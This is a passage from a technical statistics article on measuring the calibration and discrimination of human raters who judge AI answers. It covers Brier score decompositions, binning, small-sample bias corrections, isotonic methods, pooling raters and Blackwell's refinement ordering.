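Binning also breaks Murphy's equation, which requires all the answers in a group to have the same stated probability. If different values share a bin, his three terms add up to the Brier score the rater would have received by stating the bin's mean for every answer in it, not the rater's actual score.

Stephenson and colleagues worked out the difference. Inside a bin, the mean of the squared errors (*p* − *y*)² is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. The square of the mean error is what the bin adds to the reliability term. The variance of a difference splits further into the variance of *y*, plus the variance of *p*, minus twice their covariance. The variance of *y* leads to resolution and the uncertainty term, just as before. That leaves two new terms, each averaged over the bins with the usual weights:

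Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty term + within-bin variance − covariance term.

The within-bin variance measures how much the ratings in the same bin differ. The covariance term is twice the covariance of rating and outcome within bins, and is positive if the higher ratings in a bin tend to go with correct answers. Both are 0 if all the ratings in each bin are the same.

We can check this on rater D. With one bin, the reliability term and resolution are both 0, and the uncertainty term is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Each rating is 0.15 from the mean of 0.75, so the within-bin variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. The lower ratings are 0.15 below the mean, and their success rate is 0.05 above the base rate. The higher ratings are 0.15 above the mean, and their success rate is 0.05 below the base rate. The average product of these deviations is therefore −0.0075 in each half, and doubling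 it gives a covariance term of −0.015. Subtracting this term gives a total of 0.1875 + 0.0225 − (−0.015) = 0.225.

| Term | One bin | One bin per value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Within-bin variance | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Covariance term | −0.015 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Scoring the answers directly gives the same total. The average score is 0.20 for the answers rated 60% and 0.25 for those rated 90%. Someone who computed only Murphy's three terms from the single bin would report 0.1875 and conclude that D did as well as a person who always states the base rate, although D did worse.

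With more skilful forecasters the discrepancy goes the other way, and the three terms add up to more than the Brier score. Stephenson and colleagues analysed 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, which had a Brier score of 0.19. With one bin, the three terms added up to about 0.25. They did not know whether using few bins always makes the total too high, but rater D is a counterexample. The total is too high when the covariance term is larger than the within-bin variance, which happens when the success rate inside the bins rises by more than half a point for each point of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated rater it rises by a full point, so the total is too high even when calibration is perfect.

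Stephenson and colleagues suggest combining the two extra terms with resolution to form a "generalized resolution". This restores a three-term equation, and in their Pacific example generalized resolution changed much less with the number of bins than ordinary resolution did. It is less helpful for D, whose generalized resolution is 0 − 0.0225 − 0.015 = −0.0375 with one bin and 0.0025 with a bin for each value. The single bin hides D's calibration error, which lowers generalized resolution instead, and a negative resolution makes no sense in Murphy's terms.

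### Round numbers and bin edges

People prefer round numbers, whereas a classifier's confidence can be a number like 0.8137. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied the percentages that respondents to the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey, gave when asked about their own futures. In the working-paper version, they report that the answers cluster at multiples of 10 and 5. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Answers of 25 and 75 were more common than other numbers ending in 5, and each person's rounding habits were fairly stable over the years.

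Because of these habits, ratings often fall exactly on the edges of equal-width bins, which are usually round numbers too, so the analyst needs a rule for placing them. Kumar and colleagues put them in the lower bin, but the opposite rule would be just as reasonable. The choice hardly matters for a classifier, because few of its confidences land exactly on an edge, but it can greatly change the measured error for people. Suppose a rater says 60% about 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 70% about 50 others, of which 25 are correct, and the analyst uses five equal-width bins. If 60% goes in the lower bin, the two ratings are in separate bins and the ECE is 0.2. If it goes in the upper bin with the 70% ratings, the mean confidence and the success rate are both 65%, and the ECE is 0.

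In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues asked people to classify blood cells and averaged the results over both edge rules. This avoids an arbitrary choice between the rules but doesn't remove the cancellation. In the example above, the average would be 0.1, half the true error. Rounding in software can also override the chosen rule. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 3 × 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.6, so a program that computes its edges this way will put a rating of 0.6 in the lower bin under either rule. Storing the ratings and edges as whole percentages prevents this.

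Rounding also has an advantage. If a person uses only a few values, each can be its own bin, so errors at different values don't cancel and no rating falls on the edge of a bin. Stephenson and colleagues call it a misconception that the decomposition requires coarser bins. The differences between values may also be worth keeping. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues coarsened 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of probability, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

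This works only if the rater has used each value often enough to give a usable success rate. Rater D's 100 answers are enough for two values, but 40 answers are too few for an eleven-point scale from 0 to 100%, because they leave fewer than four per value on average. Pooling the ratings of many people puts more answers in each group, but it lets errors cancel between people. If two raters each give the same number of 80% ratings, and one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%, their pooled ratings look perfectly calibrated. Pooled figures can describe a group of raters whose judgments will always be used together. For a single rater with too few answers per value, the analyst has to merge neighbouring values, and should choose the bin edges before seeing the outcomes and check whether other reasonable edges give a similar result.

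## What small samples do to both measures

With few answers, success rates depend partly on luck. Suppose a perfectly calibrated rater gives five answers 80% confidence each. Exactly four will be correct only 41% of the time. All five will be correct 33% of the time, and three or fewer 26% of the time. Any result other than four adds to the measured calibration error, and no result can subtract from it, because a squared or absolute gap is never negative. On average, a calibrated rater's measured error is therefore too high. The same luck spreads the success rates further apart, so measured resolution is too high as well.

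### The size of the bias

Take a rater with *N* answers in *K* bins and one stated probability per bin, and hold the number of answers in each bin fixed. Let *t*ₖ be the true success rate of bin *k*, meaning the rate over an unlimited supply of such answers. The observed rate *r*ₖ varies around *t*ₖ with variance *t*ₖ(1 − *t*ₖ)/*n*ₖ, so

average of (*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² = (*p*ₖ − *t*ₖ)² + *t*ₖ(1 − *t*ₖ)/*n*ₖ.

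The first part is the true squared gap, which is 0 for a calibrated rater. The second part is noise. The reliability term weights each bin by *n*ₖ/*N*, which cancels the *n*ₖ underneath, so every bin contributes *t*ₖ(1 − *t*ₖ)/*N* of noise however many answers it holds. If *v* is the average of *t*ₖ(1 − *t*ₖ) over the bins, which we can call the outcome variance, then

bias of the reliability term = *Kv*/*N*.

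Resolution is computed from the distances between the success rates and the base rate. Noise in the success rates again adds *Kv*/*N*, but the base rate comes from the same answers and shares some of that noise, which reduces the bias by *v*/*N* when the bins are equally full. Resolution is therefore too high by (*K* − 1)*v*/*N*. The uncertainty term is too low by *v*/*N* because the observed base rate also varies by chance. The three biases cancel in the Brier score, which is a plain average over answers and is therefore unbiased.

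The table applies these formulas to ten equally filled bins with an outcome variance of 0.2, which corresponds to a success rate of about 28% or 72%.

| | 50 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per bin | 5 | 50 |
| Bias of the reliability term | +0.04 | +0.004 |
| Bias of resolution | +0.036 | +0.0036 |
| Bias of the uncertainty term | −0.004 | −0.0004 |
| Bias of the Brier score | 0 | 0 |
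| Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated rater | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The last row uses a normal approximation, in which the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of a bin's success rate. That standard deviation is 0.2 with five answers per bin and 0.063 with fifty. For five answers, the approximation gives 0.16 and an exact binomial calculation gives 0.17. Ten times as many answers reduce the bias of the reliability term by a factor of ten, but the spurious ECE by a factor of only about three.

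Because of the bias in resolution, a rater with no discrimination can appear to have some. Suppose 72% of the answers are correct and a rater's confidence is unrelated to which ones. With 50 answers in ten bins, this rater's resolution averages 0.036, more than half of the 0.06 that rater B got through real discrimination. By the usual chi-square approximation, this rater would score above 0.06 by luck about one time in eleven. Among twenty such raters, nearly two on average would have a resolution at least as high as B's.

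The same error affects Siegert's version of the decomposition, because recalibration in hindsight uses the same answers it is scored on. Bröcker warned in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that this overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. In the example with 50 answers, the best attainable score is 0.20, but recalibration in hindsight appears to give 0.16.

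### Simulations of the bias

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a classifier that was perfectly calibrated by construction, with confidences distributed like those of a real image classifier. They drew 200 predictions at a time, sorted them into 15 equal-width bins and computed the binned error, using squared gaps and taking the square root. Over a million repetitions, the computed error was consistently large, even though the true error was zero.

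They also found that the bias grows as the true error shrinks. In the table's 500-answer column, chance adds 0.004 to the reliability term whatever the true error is. Taking the square root puts the term on the scale of the confidences, where this addition raises a calibrated rater's measured error from 0 to about 0.063, but raises that of a rater who is off by 0.20 everywhere only to about 0.21. Small samples therefore make well-calibrated and poorly calibrated raters look more alike than they are.

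*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, took random subsets of a 771-item test and computed a badly calibrated model's ECE on each. The average fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, but the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 is somewhat too small because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 items share most of their items.

Because more bins add noise and fewer bins hide errors that cancel, the total bias can be positive or negative. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size. But that number also depends on the true calibration curve, which the analyst doesn't know.

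Bins with equal counts had less bias than bins of equal width on all three image collections tested. Most of the classifiers' confidences were close to 100%, so every equal-width bin except the top one held few predictions and had a very noisy success rate. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences were more spread out. Equal-count bins should help in the same way with raters who rarely go below 80%, as long as the bin edges don't split tied ratings.

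The smaller the sample, the larger a calibration error must be before anyone can reliably detect it. Roelofs and colleagues allowed a 5% false-alarm rate and spread the confidences evenly over the scale. With fewer than 500 predictions, reliable detection required a true error above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions, even with the better of the two estimators they compared.

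### Subtracting the expected noise

The bias formula suggests a remedy, which is to estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it. Bröcker proposed this, as did Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*. The corrected terms are

reliability term = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)[(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² − *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1)],

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)[(*r*ₖ − *b*)² − *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1)] + *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1),

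uncertainty term = *b*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1).

The corrected terms still add up to the Brier score. The divisor is *n*ₖ − 1 because *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ) is too small on average in a small sample, so each bin needs at least two answers.

For rater B, who had 60 answers in one group and 40 in the other, the correction hardly matters. The reliability term falls from 0.0175 to 0.0141 and resolution falls from 0.06 to 0.0587. For the calibrated rater with 50 answers in ten bins, the correction removes the whole 0.04 from the reliability term on average. But the corrected term still varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so roughly one sample in twenty gives a value above 0.033. A rater would have to be off by 18 points at every level of confidence to have a true reliability term that large.

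About half of the corrected values for calibrated raters will be negative. Averages over raters should include these negative values, because replacing them with 0 would make the average too high again.

Call the difference *y* − *p* an answer's error. The correction works because it leaves out the product of each error with itself. The bracket in the corrected reliability term equals the average product of the errors of two different answers, taken over all pairs in the bin. The chance parts of those two errors are independent, so they average out and leave the square of the true gap. The uncorrected term also includes the square of each error, which is never negative, so chance does not average out of it.

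In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) apply the same idea without bins, so no one has to choose bin edges. They sort the predictions by confidence, multiply each error by its neighbour's error, add up the products and divide by *N*. The average result is never above the true squared error, and it falls short by at most (*V* + 1)/*N*, where *V* is the total amount by which the true gap rises and falls along the scale. The basic method assumes there are no ties, but human ratings contain many. Chatterjee and Barber extend it to handle them, but with only a few distinct ratings it is simpler to treat each value as a bin and use the corrected reliability term.

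They also provide a test of perfect calibration whose false-alarm rate holds at any sample size, but with few answers the test detects only large errors. With 50 answers, an outcome variance of 0.2 and a 5% false-alarm rate, it rejects calibration only if the estimated squared error exceeds about 0.157, which corresponds to a 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level. With 500 answers, the threshold corresponds to a gap of about 20 points.

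No such correction exists for the ordinary ECE. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting. The average of any estimate based on *n* right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial in the true success rate, and no polynomial can reproduce the sharp corner that an absolute gap has at 0.

### Assuming that success rises with confidence

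Another way to reduce noise is to assume that answers given higher confidence are correct at least as often as answers given lower confidence. Roelofs and colleagues built an estimator on this assumption. It tries one bin, then two equal-count bins, then three, and so on until a bin has a lower success rate than the bin below it. It then uses the previous number of bins. Across realistic classifiers and sample sizes, the average size of its bias was about 31% lower than that of the corrected estimator with equal-count bins, but the corrected estimator was better when calibration was perfect. Roelofs and colleagues recommend both over the standard ECE. Language-model researchers have since used their method, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

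The method is less suitable for people because it assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption by how classifiers are trained, but a human rater may really be less accurate when more confident. For example, Rater D was right 80% of the time at a confidence of 60% and 70% of the time at 90%. Two equal-count bins already violate the assumption, so the method goes back to a single bin and returns an error of 0 instead of 0.2.

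Isotonic regression is a more cautious way to use the same assumption. It starts from the success rate at each stated value and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose a rater states confidences of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% for ten answers each, with success rates of 40%, 70%, 50% and 90%. The middle two rates are out of order, so the procedure merges them into a group with a success rate of 60%, giving fitted rates of 40%, 60%, 60% and 90%.

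*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) recommends drawing reliability diagrams from these fitted rates, a method it calls CORP, because diagrams with ordinary bins are unstable. For 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, the diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins looked drastically different. CORP doesn't require choosing the number of bins. For another set of forecasts from the same station, CORP merged all those between 17% and 38% into one group, in which it rained only 12.5% of the time.

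They also use the fitted rates as the recalibrated probabilities in Siegert's score differences. The resulting miscalibration and discrimination terms are never negative and combine with the uncertainty term to give exactly the Brier score. These terms equal Murphy's whenever the success rates already rise with confidence. For rater D, CORP merges both groups at 75% and gives a miscalibration term of 0.225 − 0.1875 = 0.0375, close to Murphy's 0.04. CORP therefore detects the miscalibration that the estimator of Roelofs and colleagues misses. D's discrimination term is 0 because CORP gives no credit for confidence that rises as the success rate falls.

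Isotonic regression also reduces the false resolution of a rater who can't discriminate. With two equally filled groups, chance puts their success rates in the wrong order about half the time. The regression then merges the groups, which sets the resolution to 0 and cuts the average bias roughly in half. The reduction is greater with more groups. For 50 answers in ten groups, the bias falls from 0.036 to about 0.008 under the normal approximation. Some bias remains because the regression is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on.

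Berta and colleagues avoid this reuse through cross-validation. They fit a recalibration curve to four-fifths of the data, measure how much it improves the score on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing. Since an imperfect curve can only understate the improvement, the average result is a lower bound on the true calibration error. In a benchmark of 17 estimators with known true errors, most methods that fitted and tested on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the cross-validated ones. A curve with a few parameters estimated the absolute error slightly better than their default machine-learning model, which is encouraging for anyone with little data. But their smallest test set had 915 cases. With 50 ratings, each curve would be fitted to only 40, and the lower bound could be far too low.

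### Intervals and the cube-root rule

An estimate of calibration error needs an interval around it, but the bootstrap, the obvious way to compute one, can fail. It draws new samples from the observed ratings, with replacement, and recomputes the measure each time. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, particularly when the calibration error is small. One reason is that resampling keeps the chance gaps in the data as if they were real and then adds more noise. In the example with 50 answers, a calibrated rater has a reliability term of about 0.04 before any correction, and bootstrap copies of that rater's data average about 0.07.

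Sun and colleagues instead use the corrected estimator to derive an interval for the squared ECE. The estimator's random error shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated models, so they build the interval from a range of positive values around the estimate and add the single value 0 when the estimate is small enough to be compatible with perfect calibration. If a rater's interval includes 0, the organiser can't distinguish that rater from a calibrated one. The guarantee is for large samples with a growing number of bins, so it offers little assurance about one rater with 50 answers.

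For a small sample, checking the whole curve is more informative. Dimitriadis and colleagues keep the stated probabilities, repeatedly simulate outcomes as if those probabilities were exactly right, and redraw the isotonic curve each time. The middle 90% of these curves form a *consistency band* around the diagonal. If the rater's real curve leaves the band, it shows more miscalibration than chance usually produces. The same simulation gives a reference value for the ECE. If the rater's ECE is 0.17 and simulated calibrated raters with the same ratings average 0.16, the data provide almost no evidence of miscalibration.

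A larger sample reduces the error of the binned ECE slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) separates this error into a part due to noise and a part due to the width of the bins. With *K* equal-width bins and *N* answers, the noise is at most √(2*K* ln 2/*N*). The error from binning is at most (1 + *L*)/*K*, where *L* limits how fast the success rate can change with confidence. More bins raise the first bound and lower the second, and their sum is smallest when *K* is roughly proportional to the cube root of *N*. The combined bound then shrinks as one over the cube root of *N*, so halving it takes eight times as many answers.

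This rule describes growth and doesn't give a usable margin for a small sample. With *L* = 1 and 50 answers, the combined bound is lowest at about eight bins, where it is still 0.72. That is too large to be useful, because the error cannot exceed 1.

The cube-root rule also assumes that confidence varies continuously. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that, without some limit on how irregular the success rate can be, no estimator can be accurate in every possible case, however large the sample. That proof requires predictions that can fall anywhere in some interval, so it does not apply to raters who only use multiples of ten. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that with a few fixed values, the error in the estimated success rates shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

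### Pooling raters

Researchers usually handle small samples by combining people. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each participant judged 40 answers. With that many ratings, a perfectly calibrated person would still have an average ECE of about 0.18, assuming ten equally filled bins and an outcome variance of 0.2. Combining 20 participants gives 800 ratings and lowers this average to 0.04 if the ratings are independent. This is why at least one experiment on confidence in AI answers could compute an ECE only for whole groups.

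Pooling can hide error because one rater's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence. Suppose one rater says 80% about 50 answers and 30 are correct, while another says 80% about 50 answers and all 50 are correct. The pool has a success rate of exactly 80% and a reliability term of 0, but each rater separately has a reliability term of 0.04. When several raters use the same stated value equally often, their average reliability term equals the pooled one plus the variance between their success rates, which is 0.04 here. An organiser who relied on the pooled result would accept the first rater's 80% judgments without knowing that two in five were wrong.

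Pooling raters can overstate their resolution. One rater says 90% about every answer in an easy set, where 90% are correct. Another says 50% about every answer in an equally large hard set, where 50% are correct. Neither rater distinguishes between answers within their set, but their pooled ratings have a resolution of 0.04.

Pooled ratings also carry less information than their number suggests if everyone judges the same answers. One wrong answer that fools twenty people counts as twenty errors, although they all come from a single answer. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of ratings per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With twenty raters per answer and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. The consistency bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues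 assume independent or at least exchangeable cases, so they would be too narrow here. Simulated or resampled data should keep all the ratings of one answer together.

Scoring people separately and then averaging their scores avoids the cancellation, but it requires a corrected measure. The average ECE of twenty calibrated raters with 50 answers each is 0.16, because each rater's ECE has the same bias. The average of their corrected reliability terms is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045 if they judged different answers. The corrected average shows whether the raters are typically miscalibrated as individuals, but not which of them are.

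A multilevel model is a compromise between separate and pooled estimates. It assumes that each rater's true success rate at a given confidence varies around the group's rate, and it estimates the size of that variation from the data. A rater's estimate then moves from the group's rate toward their own observed rate by the fraction

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's rate).

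Suppose answers rated 80% are correct 80% of the time for the group, and the raters' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. One rater's answers at that rating are correct only 60% of the time. If that figure comes from 5 answers, the sampling variance is about 0.16/5 = 0.032, and the model's estimate of the rater's true rate is 75%. With 25 answers the estimate is 68%, and with 100 it is 63%. As the number of answers grows, the estimate moves from the group's rate toward the rater's observed rate.

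An analyst can cover the whole scale by fitting a line for each rater that predicts the log-odds that an answer is correct, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], from the log-odds the rater stated. A calibrated rater has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a slope of 0 means they carry no information about correctness. Ratings of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to move them slightly toward 50%.

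The model needs a fair number of raters, because two aren't enough to estimate how much raters vary. It also assumes that the raters come from one population. If a single expert works among novices, the model will pull its estimates for the expert toward those for the novices until the expert has rated many answers.

### How many answers and bins to use

The table shows how chance alone affects a calibrated rater's scores. These figures and the advice that follows come from the formulas above with an outcome variance of 0.2, not from a trial with raters. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for mean confidence minus success rate, a measure of overall over- or underconfidence that doesn't use bins.

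| Answers | ECE, 2 bins | ECE, 5 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Margin for overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | ±0.12 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | ±0.09 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | ±0.06 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | ±0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | ±0.02 |

The spurious ECE depends only on the number of answers per bin, and keeping it near 0.05 takes about 50 answers in each. That allows two bins for 100 answers and ten for 500. With so few bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, so a low ECE from two bins is weak evidence of good calibration.

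An individual rater's ECE is rarely worth publishing with fewer than about 100 answers. The Brier score and the overall gap are plain averages, so they have no small-sample bias, and an ordinary bootstrap works reasonably well for both. For measuring discrimination, the AUC is safer than raw resolution. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For a rater with no discrimination, the AUC averages 0.5 at any sample size, but with 36 correct and 14 wrong answers it will still range from about 0.32 to 0.68.

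With 100 to several hundred answers per rater, the corrected reliability term and the isotonic curve become useful, with a consistency band simulated from the rater's stated probabilities. The equivalent check for resolution is to shuffle the ratings among the answers many times and count how often the shuffled resolution is at least as high as the real one. Organisers who can't collect this many answers per rater can fit a multilevel model and publish the estimated variation between raters alongside the group's curve.

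## How a rater can be calibrated and still not tell right from wrong

Rater A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. A could have said 70% about every answer without reading any of them, by knowing that the AI system is correct 70% of the time. No amount of extra data would reveal a flaw in A's calibration.

Stating the base rate does take some knowledge. Yates shows that a person who always states the same confidence *c* gets a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*) + (*c* − *b*)², which gets worse as *c* moves away from the base rate *b*. But A knows a fact about the AI system, not about any particular answer. If an update raised the system's success rate to 85%, A would rate every answer 15 points too low until someone pointed out the change.

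*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) calls calibration a minimal requirement. People who act on miscalibrated probabilities can lose money on bets that look favourable. Calibration prevents this, but it doesn't require expertise, because a forecaster can guarantee it in the long run with a randomised procedure that uses only past forecasts and outcomes.

### Merging groups of answers

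Some calibrated raters know more than A, and we can turn their ratings into A's by discarding information. After recalibration, rater B gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being correct, and 54 are. B gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 are correct. If we instead give all 100 answers B's average confidence, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, the ratings are still perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 are correct. But resolution falls from 0.06 to 0, and the ratings are now the same as A's.

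This works for any two groups. Suppose a calibrated rater gives *n*₁ answers the probability *r*₁ and *n*₂ answers the probability *r*₂. Because the rater is calibrated, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are also the success rates. The merged group gets the average

*m* = (*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂).

The numerator is the number of correct answers in the merged group and the denominator is the number of answers, so *m* is also the group's success rate and the result is still calibrated.

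For resolution, we compare the squared distances from the base rate *b* before and after the merger. As with any average,

*n*₁(*r*₁ − *b*)² + *n*₂(*r*₂ − *b*)² = (*n*₁ + *n*₂)(*m* − *b*)² + *n*₁(*r*₁ − *m*)² + *n*₂(*r*₂ − *m*)².

The left-hand side is what the two groups contributed to resolution, apart from the division by *N*. The merged group contributes only the first term on the right. The other two terms are lost, and they simplify to

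loss of resolution = *n*₁*n*₂(*r*₁ − *r*₂)² / [*N*(*n*₁ + *n*₂)].

This is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two success rates were equal. In the example it is 60 × 40 × 0.5²/(100 × 100) = 0.06. Any coarser grouping can be made by merging two groups at a time, so the conclusion holds for every coarser grouping. The reliability term stays at 0, so the Brier score gets worse by the same amount, here from 0.15 to 0.21.

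For other strictly proper scores, Bröcker shows that the loss is the average divergence between the merged success rate and the original ones. Under the logarithmic score, the merger in the example again removes all the resolution, which was 0.147.

The proof applies only to raters who are calibrated before merging. Merging can help a miscalibrated rater such as D, whose Brier score improves when both groups of ratings become 75%.

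People sometimes merge cases without meaning to. In a forecasting study, Yates found that participants tended to say 50% when they felt they knew little about an event. If half of those events happen, this doesn't hurt calibration, but it discards any hunches the participants had. How much they felt they knew was also only weakly related to how good their forecasts were, so they may have said 50% for some events they could have told apart.

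A rater can also give every answer to the same question the same confidence, whether it is right or wrong. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this for software that estimates a language model's confidence. They generated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and made answers to harder questions less likely to be correct. An estimator that always gave 50%, the base rate, had an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.50. Another estimator ignored the answers and assigned each one its question's success rate. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83, which would suggest that it was both well calibrated and good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

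A human rater who recognises hard questions but can't follow the answers would get similar scores. That rater would give the same confidence to a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same question, so their ratings wouldn't help anyone choose between the two. Organisers who want raters to compare answers should include several answers to each question in the test and measure discrimination within questions.

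### Refinement and Blackwell's ordering

The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg used the word *refinement* for what A lacks. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) informally describes a calibrated forecaster as more refined when their stated probabilities are more concentrated near 0 and 1.

Formally, one calibrated rater is at least as refined as another if the first rater's ratings are sufficient for the second's, as C's were for B's. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) compares the imitation to passing the first rater's ratings through a "noisy channel". Merging is the simplest case because it needs no randomness.

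Calibrated experts range from perfect to what DeGroot calls "useless". A perfect forecaster says only 0 or 100% and is always right. A useless one just repeats the client's own prior probability, as A does for a client who already knows the base rate. A client who knows that A will say 70% has no reason to ask. DeGroot observes that, among calibrated experts, the best are those whose predictions the client is least able to guess in advance.

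DeGroot describes refinement as essentially a reformulation of a theory the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. For calibrated raters who judge the same answers, the answer depends only on how their ratings are distributed. Their average rating is always the base rate, as *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) notes, so the raters differ only in how their ratings spread around it. One rater is at least as informative as another, in Blackwell's sense, if the first rater's ratings are a *mean-preserving spread* of the second's. This means that we can get the first rater's ratings by moving the second's apart without changing the average, for example by splitting A's 70s into 90s and 40s.

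The spread can't hurt, because someone who receives 90s and 40s can still treat all the answers alike, as if every rating were 70. They will treat the answers differently only if they expect to do better that way, and since the ratings are calibrated, that expectation is correct on average.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* uses this ordering to test what people learned. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that cells were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's predictions. Hegeman and colleagues recalibrated each person's ratings from both phases and compared the distributions. If someone had only moved all their ratings toward 50%, recalibration would undo the change and leave the distribution as it was. If they had learned which cells were hard to classify, the recalibrated ratings would spread further apart. The recalibrated ratings from the second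 phase were only slightly more spread out, and participants who saw the AI's probabilities improved no more than those who saw only its classifications. The researchers compared the distributions by eye in an exploratory analysis, but separate tests of resolution and accuracy gave consistent results.

A less refined rater may still be worth keeping alongside a more refined one, because refinement is judged for each rater separately. Following an example of DeGroot's, suppose two raters judge 160 answers and say either 25% or 75% for each. Both say 25% about 10 answers and 75% about 90, and all 100 of these are correct. They disagree about the other 60, with each rater giving the higher figure for 30 of them, and all 60 are wrong. Each rater is perfectly calibrated, with 10 correct out of 40 at 25% and 90 correct out of 120 at 75%. Neither can identify the wrong answers alone, but together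 they identify every one, because an answer is wrong exactly when they disagree. Real raters are unlikely to complement each other so neatly, and it is odd that the ten answers both doubted are all correct. But the example does show that an organiser cannot tell from two people's separate scores how much they know between them.

### Equal resolution with different uses

Refinement is a partial ordering, so for many pairs of calibrated raters, neither is at least as refined as the other. Resolution is a single number, so it always gives a ranking or a tie, but raters can differ in important ways that it doesn't show. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* has an example about medical images, which we can restate for 600 AI answers, half of them correct.

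Rater E identifies 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones with certainty, without error, and gives each of the remaining 400 a 50% chance of being correct. Rater F gives each of 300 answers a 79% chance of being correct and each of the other 300 a 21% chance. Both raters are perfectly calibrated, and both have a resolution of exactly 1/12, or about 0.083, when F's figures are unrounded.

Suppose an organiser accepts an answer if its probability of being correct is above a threshold *t*. Each accepted answer is worth 1 − *t* if correct and −*t* if wrong, so accepting has a positive expected value only above the threshold. The table shows the average value per answer. The last row extends the published example.

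| Threshold | Answers accepted with E | Value with E | Answers accepted with F | Value with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 0.292 | 300 | 0.269 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.083 | 300 | 0.144 |
| 75% | 100 | 0.042 | 300 | 0.019 |

F is more useful when the threshold is between about 32% and 68%, and E is more useful outside that range. At 50%, E's many undecided ratings don't help, while F gives a useful rating for every answer. At 75%, the half of the answers that F rates higher barely passes and includes many wrong answers, while E can supply 100 answers that are certainly correct. An organiser's choice between them should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, so it can't be made by measuring the ratings alone.

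Other scores break the tie between E and F, but the resulting ranking doesn't hold for every decision. Under the logarithmic score, E's resolution is 0.231 and F's is 0.177, because that score gives more credit for certainty. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead recommend plotting a *Murphy curve*, which shows the average loss at every decision threshold. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one rater's curve is lower everywhere, that rater is better for every decision that depends on such a threshold. The curves for E and F cross twice, so neither rater is better for all of these decisions.

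### Confidence in the answer and in the verdict

So far we have asked whether raters can tell correct answers from wrong ones. The same ratings can give a different result when we ask whether raters can tell which of their own verdicts are mistaken.

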